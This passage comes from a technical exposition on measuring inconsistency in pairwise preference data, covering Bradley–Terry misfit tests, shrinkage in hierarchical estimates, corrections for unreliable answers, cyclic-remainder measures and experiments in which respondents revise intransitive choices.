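G² = 2 Σ observed × ln(observed / predicted) = 2 × 3 × [20 ln(20/15) + 10 ln(10/15)] ≈ 10.2.

To judge this figure we need the degrees of freedom, which are the number of free proportions minus the number of free utilities. In general, n options have n(n − 1)/2 proportions but only n − 1 free utilities, because adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change the predicted proportions (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Three options have three proportions and two free utilities, which leaves one degree of freedom. If the model were right, a value of 10.2 or more would occur about once in 700 times, so we can reject the model.

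An analyst who looked only at the utilities would report that the adviser is indifferent between the three places. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would get the same utilities, and so would someone who went round the circle all 30 times. Only the misfit would distinguish these two people, at close to zero for the coin-tosser and about 125 for the person who always chose in a circle. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) calls the conclusions "surprisingly poor" when the model is fitted to a simple intransitive game.

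The test jointly checks the assumptions that a person has one fixed set of utilities and that the noise in her answers is logistic. It rejects the model for the adviser because her utilities changed between days. She had a transitive ranking every day, so the rejection does not show that her preferences are intransitive.

### A ranking with the wrong strengths

The other adviser chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. With 30 answers per pair, A won 48 times, B 30 times and C 12 times. These totals are evenly spaced, so the step from C to B must equal the step from B to A. If we call this step d and write σ for the logistic function, the condition for A becomes

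30σ(d) + 30σ(2d) = 48.

The solution is d ≈ 0.97, which gives these predictions:

| Pair | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 73% |
| B over C | 90% | 73% |
| A over C | 70% | 87% |

The fitted utilities rank the places correctly but misstate the strength of his preferences. According to the model, his choice between A and C should be the most predictable, but it is the least predictable. Forecasts based on these utilities would be off by about 17 percentage points on every pair.

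This adviser's misfit is 17.5, again on one degree of freedom. That is larger than the misfit for Jim's adviser, although his majority choices fit a ranking and hers do not. Both advisers chose A over B, B over C, and C over A about 17 points more often than their fitted utilities predict. But he also has a strong underlying ranking, so the cycle does not show in his majority choices. A large misfit therefore does not mean that a respondent's majority choices form a cycle.

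The fitted utilities can even rank the options in the wrong order. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) points out that the order of the utilities in a Bradley-Terry model always matches the order of the options' summed win probabilities, known as the Borda count. When all pairs come up equally often, these sums equal the observed shares of wins, so the fit ranks options by how often they won. Suppose a respondent finds A unusual and hard to compare with anything. She chooses A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C 95% of the time. Her majority choices rank A first, but B wins more often overall because it nearly always beats C. The fitted utilities therefore put B first and predict that she will choose A over B only 39% of the time.

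This cannot happen if the proportions satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because an option that beats another must then do at least as well against every third option. An analyst who wants only a ranking should compare the fitted order with the majority choices before relying on it.

### Unequal numbers of questions

The results for Jim's adviser also depend on Jim having offered every pair equally often. Suppose he had offered A and C 60 times instead of 30, and she had still chosen C two thirds of the time. C would have the largest share of wins and A the smallest, so the fit would rank the places C, B, A and predict that she chooses C over A 57% of the time. If he had instead doubled the number of choices between A and B, the ranking would be A, C, B. Both rankings result from which pair Jim offered most often, not from her preferences.

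*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes how, when the true probabilities do not fit the model, maximum likelihood finds the closest transitive approximation, giving more weight to pairs with more answers. For graded answers, such as "I much prefer A", a misspecified fit to a complete and balanced survey still recovers the part of the answers that differences in score can explain.

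Leaving out a pair is worse. If Jim had never offered A against C, the model would fit the other two pairs with zero misfit, using steps of 0.69 each. It would predict that his adviser chooses A over C 80% of the time, but she actually chooses C 67% of the time. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove the corresponding result for graded answers, that their test cannot detect a cycle if the pairs in a survey never close a loop.

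### Strength of preference or care in answering

Suppose one respondent chooses A over B 90% of the time and another chooses A over B 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives the first a utility gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and the second a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The first gap is more than five times as large, but this may be because the first respondent answers more carefully, not because her preference is stronger.

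The model assumes that the random part of every utility has the same spread for everyone. If we drop this assumption, the choice probability becomes

P(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(v(A) − v(B)))),

where v is how much the respondent values each option and λ is her precision, which is higher when her answers contain less noise. The data determine only the product λv. A respondent with strong preferences and noisy answers can have exactly the same choice proportions as one with weak preferences and careful answers. Repeating the questions does not help, because the expected rate of reversals also depends only on this product.

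The same confusion affects comparisons over time. Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants became more consistent over five rounds, so utilities fitted to the last round would probably be further apart than those fitted to the first, even if nobody had come to care more about the lotteries.

Differences in how consistently people answer also affect average utilities. Suppose one person chooses A over B 90% of the time, and five people choose B over A 60% of the time. A logit model gives the first person a utility gap of 2.20 in favour of A and each of the others a gap of 0.41 in favour of B. The average slightly favours A, because 2.20 is more than five times 0.41. If all six care equally and differ only in how carefully they answer, the average favours A only because the person who prefers A answers more carefully.

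Analysts sometimes rescale each person's utilities so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This removes λ, but also any real difference in how much people care. Someone who finds the options nearly equal then counts as much as someone to whom the choice matters a great deal.

Ratios of one person's coefficients are safer to compare. Suppose a respondent's fitted utility for a flat falls by 0.02 for every extra euro of rent and by 0.2 for every extra minute of travel. For a less careful respondent, it falls by 0.004 and 0.04. Both would pay €10 more in rent to save a minute, because λ cancels in the ratio. We can compare and average these amounts without knowing how careful each person was, although €10 may matter more to one person than to another. To learn how strong a preference is, a researcher needs other evidence, such as response times or what people give up to get their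 preferred option.

### Estimates from a few answers

Maximum likelihood often has no solution for an individual who has given few answers. If a respondent always chooses A over B, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their estimated utilities grows, so the best estimate of the gap is infinite. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) uses graph theory to identify when this happens. With three options and one answer per pair, the estimated gaps are infinite if the answers fit a ranking and zero if they form a cycle. Repeating the questions helps only slowly, because someone who chooses A over B 80% of the time will still give the same answer five times in a row about a third of the time.

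Researchers therefore usually estimate everyone's utilities together. In a hierarchical Bayes model, each person's utilities come from a group-wide distribution, typically normal, which the researcher estimates from the same data. Mixed logit makes similar assumptions, but in the classical version the researcher first estimates the group's distribution by maximum likelihood and then uses each person's answers to estimate where she lies within it. *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths* (Huber and Train, 2000) compares the two approaches and finds that they give similar estimates for individuals.

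Both approaches pull each person's estimate towards the group average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, give the formula for several attributes at once. For a single utility gap it reduces to

estimate = (1 − b) × own estimate + b × group average,

b = s² / (s² + V),

where s² is the sampling variance of the person's own estimate and V is the variance of the true gaps between people. The formula is exact for normally distributed data and approximate for choices.

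Suppose the group's average gap is 1 in favour of A, and V is also 1. A respondent chooses B over A in 8 out of 10 repetitions. The estimate from her answers alone is −1.39, with a sampling variance of 1/(10 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.625, so b is 38% and her final estimate is −0.47. The model predicts that she will choose B about 61% of the time. If she had answered 40 times in the same proportions, b would be 14% and the prediction would be 74%.

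Shrinkage makes sense when the group is a good guide to the individual. If someone chooses B eight times out of ten, that could easily be luck, and in a group that mostly prefers A, it often will be. But if she really does prefer B, shrinkage understates her preference. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) explains that shrinkage is stronger when the analyst assumes people differ little, and that this assumption matters less as each person gives more answers.

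The fit is worst for a respondent who consistently chooses in a cycle. Suppose she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A ten times out of ten. The group's average utility is 1 higher for A than for B and 1 higher for B than for C, and the gap between any two options has a standard deviation of 1 across people. Equal utilities fit her own answers best, so the order in her hierarchical estimate comes from the group. The estimate puts A above B and B above C by about 0.2 each, and predicts that she will choose A over C 60% of the time, although she has never done so.

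Her estimate looks like that of someone with average tastes and rather noisy answers, because the model has treated her consistency as noise and used other people's preferences to estimate hers. If only a few respondents are like her, the overall fit will barely worsen, so an analyst would have to compare predicted and observed choices for each person to notice the problem.

Preferences that change between occasions cause a milder version of this problem. *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models* (2019) simulated groups of 250 or 1,000 people who made 8 or 16 choices each. Tastes varied from person to person and from choice to choice. In every condition, models that allowed only for differences between people predicted choices less accurately than models that allowed for both kinds of variation.

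### How accurate individual estimates are

Nobody can observe a real person's utilities, so researchers test the accuracy of their estimates by simulating answers from invented respondents with known utilities and trying to recover those utilities. *Computing Nash equilibria for product design* (2025) did this with a hierarchical Bayes model. The estimates were more accurate when answers were less noisy, products had fewer features and respondents were more alike. We would expect the last result from shrinkage toward the group average, which is a better guide to each person when people resemble each other.

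But predictive accuracy hardly depended on how much the simulated respondents differed. A model can therefore predict choices about equally well in two groups while recovering individual utilities better in one than in the other. This matters because researchers can usually check only predictive accuracy when they study real respondents. The authors were not surprised by their less intuitive results, since earlier simulations, including those in *Analyzing the capabilities of the HB logit model for choice-based conjoint analysis*, had found something similar.

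Simulations like these give every respondent a utility function, so they test how well the method recovers one only when its main assumption is true. What the method produces for someone without a utility function, like the respondent with the settled cycle, remains untested.

Liu and Zhang used real yogurt purchases instead. They compared a hierarchical Bayes model with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many artificial data sets that makes predictions from new tables without further fitting. When the data were suitably arranged, TabPFN predicted later purchases better. Its advantage was largest for customers with 10 to 40 recorded purchases, which Liu and Zhang attribute to shrinkage distorting the hierarchical model's estimates for people with unusual tastes. This is plausible, since a model that assumes tastes are normally distributed treats unusual estimates as probable errors. But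 TabPFN differs from the hierarchical model in other ways too, and it does not estimate utilities, so its better predictions do not show that it can recover them.

A less drastic remedy is to stop assuming that tastes follow a normal distribution. In *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) start with a rough guess about how utilities are distributed in the group. They use it to work out the range of plausible utilities for each person, average these ranges to improve the guess, and repeat. In simulations and on real data, including product choices, this was more accurate than keeping the initial guess. The method should better estimate the utilities of people with unusual tastes, especially if there are several of them, but it still gives everyone a utility function.

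### Correcting for unreliable answers

Another approach is to measure how unreliable the answers are and correct for it. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to do this for conjoint surveys, in which people choose between two products, candidates or policies with randomly assigned attributes. The researchers repeated eight published political science studies with new respondents. At the end of each set of five questions, they asked the first one again with the two options swapped.

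When a question was repeated, people gave the same answer 77% of the time on average, and between 73% and 81% in the individual studies. None of the 9,472 people in the project reported noticing the repetition. In a separate survey given twice, about a week apart, people repeated 80% of their conjoint choices and 87% to 97% of their answers to simpler, ordinary questions about the same policies and parties.

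Clayton and colleagues treat wrong answers as slips with probability τ. The share of repeated answers that agree is then

R = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ),

so R = 75% implies that about 15% of answers are wrong. Because slips move the observed share towards one half, the researchers use

corrected share = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ),

and divide the estimated effect of any attribute by 1 − 2τ. At R = 75%, an observed share of 60% becomes 64%, and an effect of 10 percentage points becomes 14.

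The correction can also reverse comparisons between groups. Suppose an attribute changes older people's choices by 10 points and younger people's by 9, but older people repeat 90% of their answers when asked again and younger people only 70%. After correction, the effects are 11 points for older people and 14 for younger people. The younger group cared more about the attribute, but its noisier answers had reduced its measured effect by more.

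The method can estimate group averages even if the error rate varies between people and questions, provided that the rate is unrelated to what people prefer. Clayton and colleagues found no systematic relationship between reliability and the options' attributes, except in artificially extreme cases. This seems to conflict with the evidence that people make more errors when two gambles are close in value. One possible explanation is that different people find different pairs difficult, so average reliability is about the same for each pair. If so, a single error rate could fit a group well even though it fits each member badly.

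Correcting an individual's answers also requires care about when the repeated question comes. If Jim estimated his adviser's error rate by comparing her answers on randomly chosen days, he would find that she repeats herself 56% of the time, which implies that a third of her answers are wrong. The corrected share for each choice would then be

(2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 1.

The correction would turn three sensible rankings into a cycle, in which she appears to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A every time. If he asked her twice in the same meeting, she would never contradict herself, so the estimated error rate would be zero and he would leave her answers unchanged. Clayton and colleagues repeat the question within moments, which guards against this mistake unless preferences change that quickly.

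### Choosing an error model

An analyst must assume something about errors, and the assumption affects the estimated preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model, the second adviser's 70% share for A over C is evidence that he prefers A only slightly. If each pair can have its own error rate, as for Si's respondent, his answers fit the ranking A, B, C perfectly with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30%, and he may strongly prefer A to C. This second account fits better because it leaves the strength of his preferences unspecified.

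A published example comes from choices between gambles. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, reanalysed 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults. They assumed that people value an amount of money x at

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r),

where a higher r means more aversion to risk. They then fitted two models of error. One adds noise to the utility of each gamble, as the Bradley–Terry model does. The other adds noise to r itself, as if people felt more cautious at some moments than at others. Both also allow for a small rate of pure slips.

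| | Noise in the utilities | Noise in risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | r = 0.66 | r = 0.75 |
| Most risk-averse fifth | r = 1.46 | r = 1.87 |

The difference in r for the whole sample matters for predictions, though it may look small. A coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth about $13 if r is 0.66 and about $6 if r is 0.75. Both estimates come from the same choices and the same utility formula, and only the assumption about errors differs.

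The discrepancy arises because raising r changes the scale of the utilities as well as their order. For example, anyone with r above 0.19 should prefer $5 for certain to a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. With noise in the utilities and a precision of 1, someone with r = 0.75 takes the gamble 22% of the time, but someone with r = 3 takes it 39% of the time. At high values of r, the utilities of all these amounts are nearly equal, so the noise dominates and the choice becomes almost random. The model therefore predicts that extremely cautious people will gamble more often than moderately cautious ones. If the noise is in r instead, the probability of gambling always falls as r rises.

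The problem of scale and noise can also bias the estimated preference. Fitting the model with noisy utilities to the most risk-averse fifth gives a precision of 129, compared with 0.28 for the whole sample. When Apesteguia and Ballester held the precision at the whole sample's value, the estimate of r for this group fell from 1.46 to 0.71, barely above the average for everyone. An analyst who assumed that all respondents were equally noisy would have concluded that the most cautious people were nearly typical. In the other model, fixing the precision in the same way left the estimate almost unchanged, at 1.92.

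Some estimates are less sensitive to the choice of model. When Apesteguia and Ballester applied the two models to choices between earlier and later payments, they estimated yearly discount rates of 27% and 26%. Noise in r is also not always the better assumption, because without the added slips it implies that nobody ever chooses a gamble that is worse at every level of risk aversion, and people sometimes do. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) accepts much of the criticism of noisy utilities but argues that some of it goes too far, because it is not clear that more risk-averse people should choose the safer gamble more often in every decision.

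An analyst can fit both models and check which better predicts answers left out of the fit. If neither clearly predicts better, she should report both estimates, because the margin of error from either model alone doesn't include the difference between the two estimates.

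## Measuring how far one person's answers are from any utility function

An error model assumes that a respondent has a utility function. An analyst can also measure how far the respondent's answers are from fitting any utility function, without assuming how the misfit arose. The right measure depends on whether the respondent said only which option she preferred or also by how much.

### Counting the answers that do not fit

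For choices between pairs, the simplest measure is the smallest number of answers an analyst would have to change to make them all fit a ranking. Houtman and Maks proposed a version of this in 1985, which finds the largest set of answers that fit a ranking and discards the rest. The count is the same whether the analyst deletes the remaining answers or flips them, because the ranking implies the opposite answer to each one. Graph theorists call finding this number the minimum feedback arc set problem. They draw an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser and look for the fewest arrows whose removal would break every cycle.

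Reversing one choice removes a cycle among three options. The majority choices of Tversky's first student, who chose among five gambles, need three reversals. Fewer would not be enough, because the choices contain five cyclic triples and no single choice belongs to more than two of them. No set of answers about five options needs more than three reversals.

Random answers provide a benchmark for these numbers. Suppose someone tosses a coin to answer each of the ten pairs among five options. Of the 1,024 possible answer patterns, 120 already fit a ranking, 480 fit one after one answer is reversed, 400 after two and 24 after three. The average is 1.3 reversals, so the best-fitting ranking agrees with an average of 87% of a coin-tosser's answers. A ranking that fits 87% of a respondent's answers is therefore no evidence that she has preferences.

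A computer can check all 120 rankings of five options, but 15 options have 1.3 trillion rankings. Better search methods can still handle 15 options. However, niplav, writing on the forum LessWrong about repairing inconsistent preferences, shows that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

### Longer lists and the swaps index

When a survey also offers longer lists, picking the second-best of four options is a smaller mistake than picking the worst, but the Houtman–Maks measure treats them alike. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose a swaps index that distinguishes them. For each possible ranking, the analyst counts how many options on each list rank above the chosen one and adds up the counts. The index is the smallest total across all rankings.

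Suppose a respondent makes four choices:

| Options offered | Her choice | Better options she passed over, if she ranks them A, B, C, D | The same, if she ranks them D, A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | D | 3 | 0 |
| A, B | A | 0 | 0 |
| B, C | B | 0 | 0 |
| C, D | C | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 3 | 1 |

Each ranking contradicts one choice, so the Houtman–Maks measure is 1 and does not distinguish between them. The swaps index is also 1, but only the ranking D, A, B, C gives that value. By this index, her mistake was choosing C over D. In a survey of only pairs, no choice can pass over more than one better option, so the swaps index equals the number of flips.

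*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* presents the index as a measure of lost welfare, unlike measures that count violations of a consistency condition or add up the money lost in cycles. But it is a crude measure. If her true ranking is D, A, B, C, she took her least favourite option instead of her favourite when she chose C over D. This adds only 1 to the total, because A and B were not on that list.

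Apesteguia and Ballester also showed that the index recovers a person's true ranking under many models of imperfect choice. If, for every pair of options, she chooses the better one more than half the time, then with enough repetitions her true ranking will contradict the fewest answers. But if something about one question usually makes her choose the worse option, the nearest ranking may include that mistake however often she answers. Lu (2023) extends the result to consumers who choose how much of each good to buy, under a condition that only some models of behaviour meet.

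### Answers with numbers

Some surveys ask how many times as valuable one option is as another. These answers can conflict even when they all imply the same ranking. Suppose a respondent says that A is 10 times as valuable as B, B is 10 times as valuable as C, and A is 10 times as valuable as C. The first two answers imply that A is 100 times as valuable as C, which contradicts the third. But all three answers fit the ranking A, B, C, so none needs flipping.

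Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, describe a way to split such answers into a part that fits a utility function and a cyclic remainder. The first step is to take logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. Writing y(A,B) for the logarithm of her answer about A and B, the analyst then chooses scores s that minimize

Σ [y(A,B) − (s(A) − s(B))]²,

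where the sum runs over all the pairs. If she has compared every pair once, each option's score is the sum of its logarithms against the other options, divided by the number of options. With logarithms to base 10, A scores (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3, B scores (−1 + 1)/3 = 0, and C scores −2/3.

| Comparison | Her answer | Logarithm | Difference in scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
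| B to C | 10 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C to A | 1/10 | −1 | −4/3 | 1/3 |

If we set C's value to 1, B is worth 10^(2/3) ≈ 4.6 and A is worth 10^(4/3) ≈ 21.5. The squared logarithms add up to 3, the squared score differences to 8/3 and the squared remainders to 1/3, so 11% of the variation is cyclic. The last two sums always add up to the first, because the method makes the score differences and the remainders perpendicular, like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle.

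No choice of scores could remove the remainder, because differences in scores always add up to zero around a circle, but her logarithms add up to 1, which corresponds to a factor of 10. Jiang and colleagues compare this to currency trading. If a trader could change dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars at a profit, no single set of prices would explain the exchange rates.

The percentage can mislead because it depends on how far apart the options are. If the respondent had answered 1,000, 1,000 and 100,000, her answers would still conflict by a factor of 10, but only 0.8% of the variation would be cyclic. It is therefore best to report the size of the conflict as well.

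Applying the method to yes-or-no answers by coding them as 1 and −1 would also be a mistake. Someone who consistently ranks the options A, B, C would then produce the logarithms in the table, and 11% of the variation in her answers would appear to be cyclic. For repeated choices, an analyst can use the logarithm of the odds instead, provided that the respondent did not give the same answer every time. By this measure, the answers of Jim's adviser, who chose each place over the next around the circle two thirds of the time, are 100% cyclic. The other adviser's answers, with choice rates of 90%, 90% and 70%, are 40% cyclic.

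With more options, the cyclic part can be local or global. Jiang and colleagues imagine food lovers who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The cycles are then among closely ranked options, so the ranking is reliable on a coarse scale but not on a fine one. If a survey leaves out some pairs, the answers can also contain a longer cycle without any cyclic triple. The calculation is an ordinary least-squares regression whether or not pairs are missing, so it remains quick even when there are too many options to find the fewest flips.

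### Six researchers and 15 pieces of research

Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six people questions of this kind. All six worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Each spent one or two hours comparing 15 works, ranging from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. For each pair, they said how many times as valuable one work was as the other.

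Sempere's application sorted the works as the answers came in and skipped any pair whose order already followed from earlier answers, so nobody could say that A was better than B, B better than C and C better than A. The absence of such cycles is therefore not evidence that the researchers' preferences were transitive. Their estimates of relative value still conflicted. Misha Yagudin's answers along one chain of works implied that the last was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as the first, but when he compared the two directly he said 33. For two of the works that Gavin Leech compared, one route through his comparisons gave a ratio of 10 and another gave 50,000.

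The researchers mostly agreed on the order of the works but not on how much they differed in value. Fin Moorhouse rated the work he considered most valuable about 130,000 times as highly as the one he considered least valuable, while Leech's ratio was about 4 trillion. Sempere had hoped to use the group's average as a standard for judging research, but became more sceptical after seeing the results. He also noted that the participants had spent little time on the task and that some were unsure what "value" meant.

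Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalysed the data with a regression on the logarithms, which is the same least-squares calculation with an error term. The typical size of the errors measures how inconsistent each person was. For five of the six people it was between 0.86 and 1.04 in natural logarithms, so a typical answer was off by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Errors of this size can explain Yagudin's conflict. His 400 and 33, which differ by a factor of 12, come from four answers, and four independent errors with a typical factor of 2.4 combine into a typical factor of 5.7. About one in seven loops of four answers would be off by a factor of 12 or more in either direction.

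Leech's score was 2.22, or a factor of about 9, although Sempere had described him as generally consistent because he was trying to be. When Moss removed four of Leech's answers, the score fell to 0.87, in line with the others' scores. A few extreme answers can dominate a least-squares fit, so Moss recommends regression methods that give them less weight.

Moss was also more impressed than Sempere by how well the researchers agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the group scored 0.70, and pairs of researchers scored between 0.40 and 0.91. But two people can score well largely by agreeing that information theory matters far more than a forum comment, and still differ tenfold about a particular work. Even with all six people's answers combined, Moss's 95% interval for the value of Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times that of a reference paper.

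Sempere and Moss also disagree about whether respondents should try to be consistent. Sempere suggests that participants revise their estimates until they fit together better, and only then discuss them with each other. Moss advises against trying to be consistent, because someone who works out each new answer from her earlier ones is no longer giving a fresh judgement. This is a good reason not to encourage consistency while respondents are still answering. If the respondent in the example had calculated her third answer as 10 × 10 = 100, her measured inconsistency would be zero, but her estimates might be no more accurate. She could still reconsider her answers afterwards, as long as the survey keeps the first ones.

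### Testing whether the remainder is more than noise

Jiang and colleagues called the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, but they did not say how large it had to be before an analyst should worry. Singh and Davidov turn it into a significance test. Their statistic is

R = Σ n(A,B) [ȳ(A,B) − (s(A) − s(B))]²,

where n(A,B) is the number of times the respondent compared A and B, and ȳ(A,B) is the average of her answers. If there is no cyclic part and the errors are independent and normal with variance σ², then R/σ² has a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom counted as for the Bradley–Terry misfit.

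Suppose that the respondent who answered 10, 10 and 10 is about as noisy as most of Sempere's researchers, with an error of 0.87 in natural logarithms. After one round, R/σ² is 2.3 on one degree of freedom, and chance would produce a value at least that large 13% of the time. If her average answers stay the same over three rounds, R/σ² rises to 7.0, and that figure falls below 1%. Repeating the questions also lets us estimate σ, because answers to the same question differ only through noise. Sempere's researchers did not repeat questions, so we cannot tell from their answers whether the conflicts were noise or lasting inconsistencies.

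The older approach, which Kendall and Smith introduced in 1940, is to count cyclic triples. Singh and Davidov compared the methods by simulating 30 options with ten comparisons of every pair and two overlapping cycles among four of the options:

| Method | How often it detected the cycles |
|---|---|
| Counting cyclic triples | 7.8% |
| Counting triples whose average answers conflict significantly | 49.6% |
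| Singh and Davidov's test | 81.8% |

Counting cyclic triples detects inconsistency little more often than the 5% expected from false alarms alone. It uses only the direction of each majority, so a strong preference counts the same as a slight one, and it misses conflicts that do not reverse any order, like the one in the example. Counting significant conflicts takes some account of the size of each majority, but a barely significant conflict still counts as much as a very large one. With thirty options, there are also 4,060 triples, about 200 of which would look significant by chance. Singh and Davidov's test adds up the sizes of all the discrepancies, so a few large ones can stand out.

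A test that focuses on particular triples can detect cycles more often than the general test, but only if the analyst chooses the right triples. In another simulation, with three weaker cycles, the focused test detected them 71% of the time, compared with 37% for the general test. When the cycles were stronger but the analyst chose the wrong triples, the focused test detected them 35% of the time, while the general test almost always did.

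As with the Bradley–Terry misfit, a significant result does not mean that the respondent's preferences run in a circle. It also does not identify the options responsible. Singh and Davidov found significant misfit in all nine basketball seasons they analysed, but a team involved in cycles one season had only about an even chance of being in one the next. They also offer a version for yes-or-no answers but do not consider it fully satisfactory. For a respondent who gives only such answers, the Bradley–Terry misfit and the repeated-question tests are better choices.

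### Choosing the nearest ranking

An analyst can most easily remove the inconsistency by replacing the answers with the nearest ranking, without consulting the respondent, but several rankings are often equally near. A cycle among A, B and C has three nearest rankings, because reversing any one of the answers removes the cycle. Tversky's first student has five, and each gamble comes first in one of them. A mixture would need the same five rankings to explain his choices. If software returns only one of them, the gamble it ranks first is an arbitrary pick for the student's favourite. Missing answers can create more ties, and niplav notes that when there are no answers, every ranking is equally near.

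Even a unique repair can be wrong. In an example from niplav, someone prefers D to C, C to both A and B, and both A and B to D, and has never compared A with B. These answers form two cycles, one through A and one through B. "D over C" belongs to both, so every nearest ranking flips it, even though she may have been surer of this answer than of any other. The method assumes that all her answers were equally likely to be mistakes, and that a few mistakes are more plausible than many.

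An analyst who knows the error rates can judge which answer was more likely a mistake. Suppose a respondent answers A over B, B over C, and C over A, and that repeated questions have shown error rates of 10%, 10% and 40% on these pairs. The ranking A, B, C would produce her answers with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324. The other two nearest rankings would each produce them with probability 0.054, so the analyst has good reason to think the choice between A and C was the mistake.

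Least squares avoids ties by spreading the error across all the answers. In the earlier example, it changes each of the three numerical answers by a factor of 2.15, as if each were slightly wrong. This is reasonable for ordinary noise, but not if she mistyped one of them. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimizing the sum of the absolute errors instead of their squares, which is less sensitive to outliers. But with only three answers, this method cannot identify the mistyped one, because changing any one answer by a factor of 10 gives the same total error as spreading the change over all three. Identifying it would require other comparisons involving the same options.

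A Bradley–Terry model with a cyclic term leaves the answers as they are and uses the remainder to help predict later choices.

### Letting people revise

The alternative is to show the respondent the conflict and let her decide what to change. In *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, Sempere gives this as a reason to ask people to compare pairs of options. If they compared every option with one fixed reference, their answers could never conflict, so nothing would prompt them to reconsider.

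Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested revision on 110 people, mostly students. They first offered participants rules that would make some choices for them. One was transitivity, under which anyone who chose A over B and B over C would receive A rather than C. Participants could accept each rule or choose for themselves, and 83% accepted transitivity. Only 11% accepted an opposite rule, which would have given them C, so people were not simply agreeing to whatever they were offered.

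The participants then chose between lotteries, and 43% of those who had accepted transitivity as a rule violated it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed these participants each violation beside the rule. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. Any original or revised decision might count for real money.

| Response | Transitivity (41 violations) | Opposite rule (22 violations) |
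|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict | 17% | 23% |
| Made changes that did not resolve it, or changed both | 12% | 27% |

The contrast between the columns is good evidence that most of these people regarded their intransitive choices as mistakes. MacCrimmon's business executives may have revised their choices to look consistent, but the contrast answers much of that worry here, because a general wish to please would have affected both columns. Still, the numbers are small, and the table leaves out people who never accepted the rule. People may also have left conflicts unresolved for reasons other than a considered defence of their choices. Across all the rules in the experiment, they left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given rule and 40% the last time. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that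 fatigue explains the increase, although it was not statistically significant.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data for each rule separately. They found that people treated violations as mistakes only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The four other rules, including always choosing the same option from the same pair, showed no reliable difference from their opposites. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, with smaller effects, but did not test transitivity, so the evidence on transitivity still comes from the original 41 violations.

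Revision assumes that the respondent can recognize her mistake when she sees the answers together. She may instead change whichever answer takes the least effort, or follow a hint from the researcher. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that experiments of this kind all involve some "education" or "preaching". A survey can limit this influence by showing the conflicting answers in random order, describing the conflict neutrally, and offering "leave my answers as they are" as prominently as the other choices. It should also store both the original answers, which show how noisy her choices were, and the revisions, which show which answers she rejects. An analyst could then check whether people change the same answers that the nearest-ranking method would flip.

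Sometimes a person's answers form a cycle even though none of them was a mistake. The three rankings nearest to the answers Jim's adviser gave are the ones she held on her three teaching days, so whichever one Jim picked would be wrong on the other two days. She could explain the cycle if he showed it to her.

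## Models that go beyond one utility function with uniform error

A respondent may study her cycle and still stand by every answer. To describe her choices, an analyst has to give up part of the standard model, which assumes one utility function and the same amount of noise in every comparison. There are four main alternatives, starting with the one that gives up least:

| What changes | P(A,B) | Source of inconsistency it suits | What the analyst gives up |
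|---|---|---|---|
| Noise varies by pair | F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A,B)) | Some pairs are harder to compare | Reading strength of preference from choice proportions |
| Several utility functions | w₁σ(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + w₂σ(u₂(A) − u₂(B)) + … | Preferences that change between occasions | A single ranking |
| Utility depends on the question | σ(u(A, q) − u(B, q)) | Framing and context effects | A utility that holds for every wording or list |
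| Each pair has its own value | σ(v(A,B)) | Attribute-by-attribute comparison | Utilities for single options |

Here σ is the logistic function, F is any increasing function with F(−x) = 1 − F(x), and q stands for the wording, layout or list.

### Noise that varies by pair

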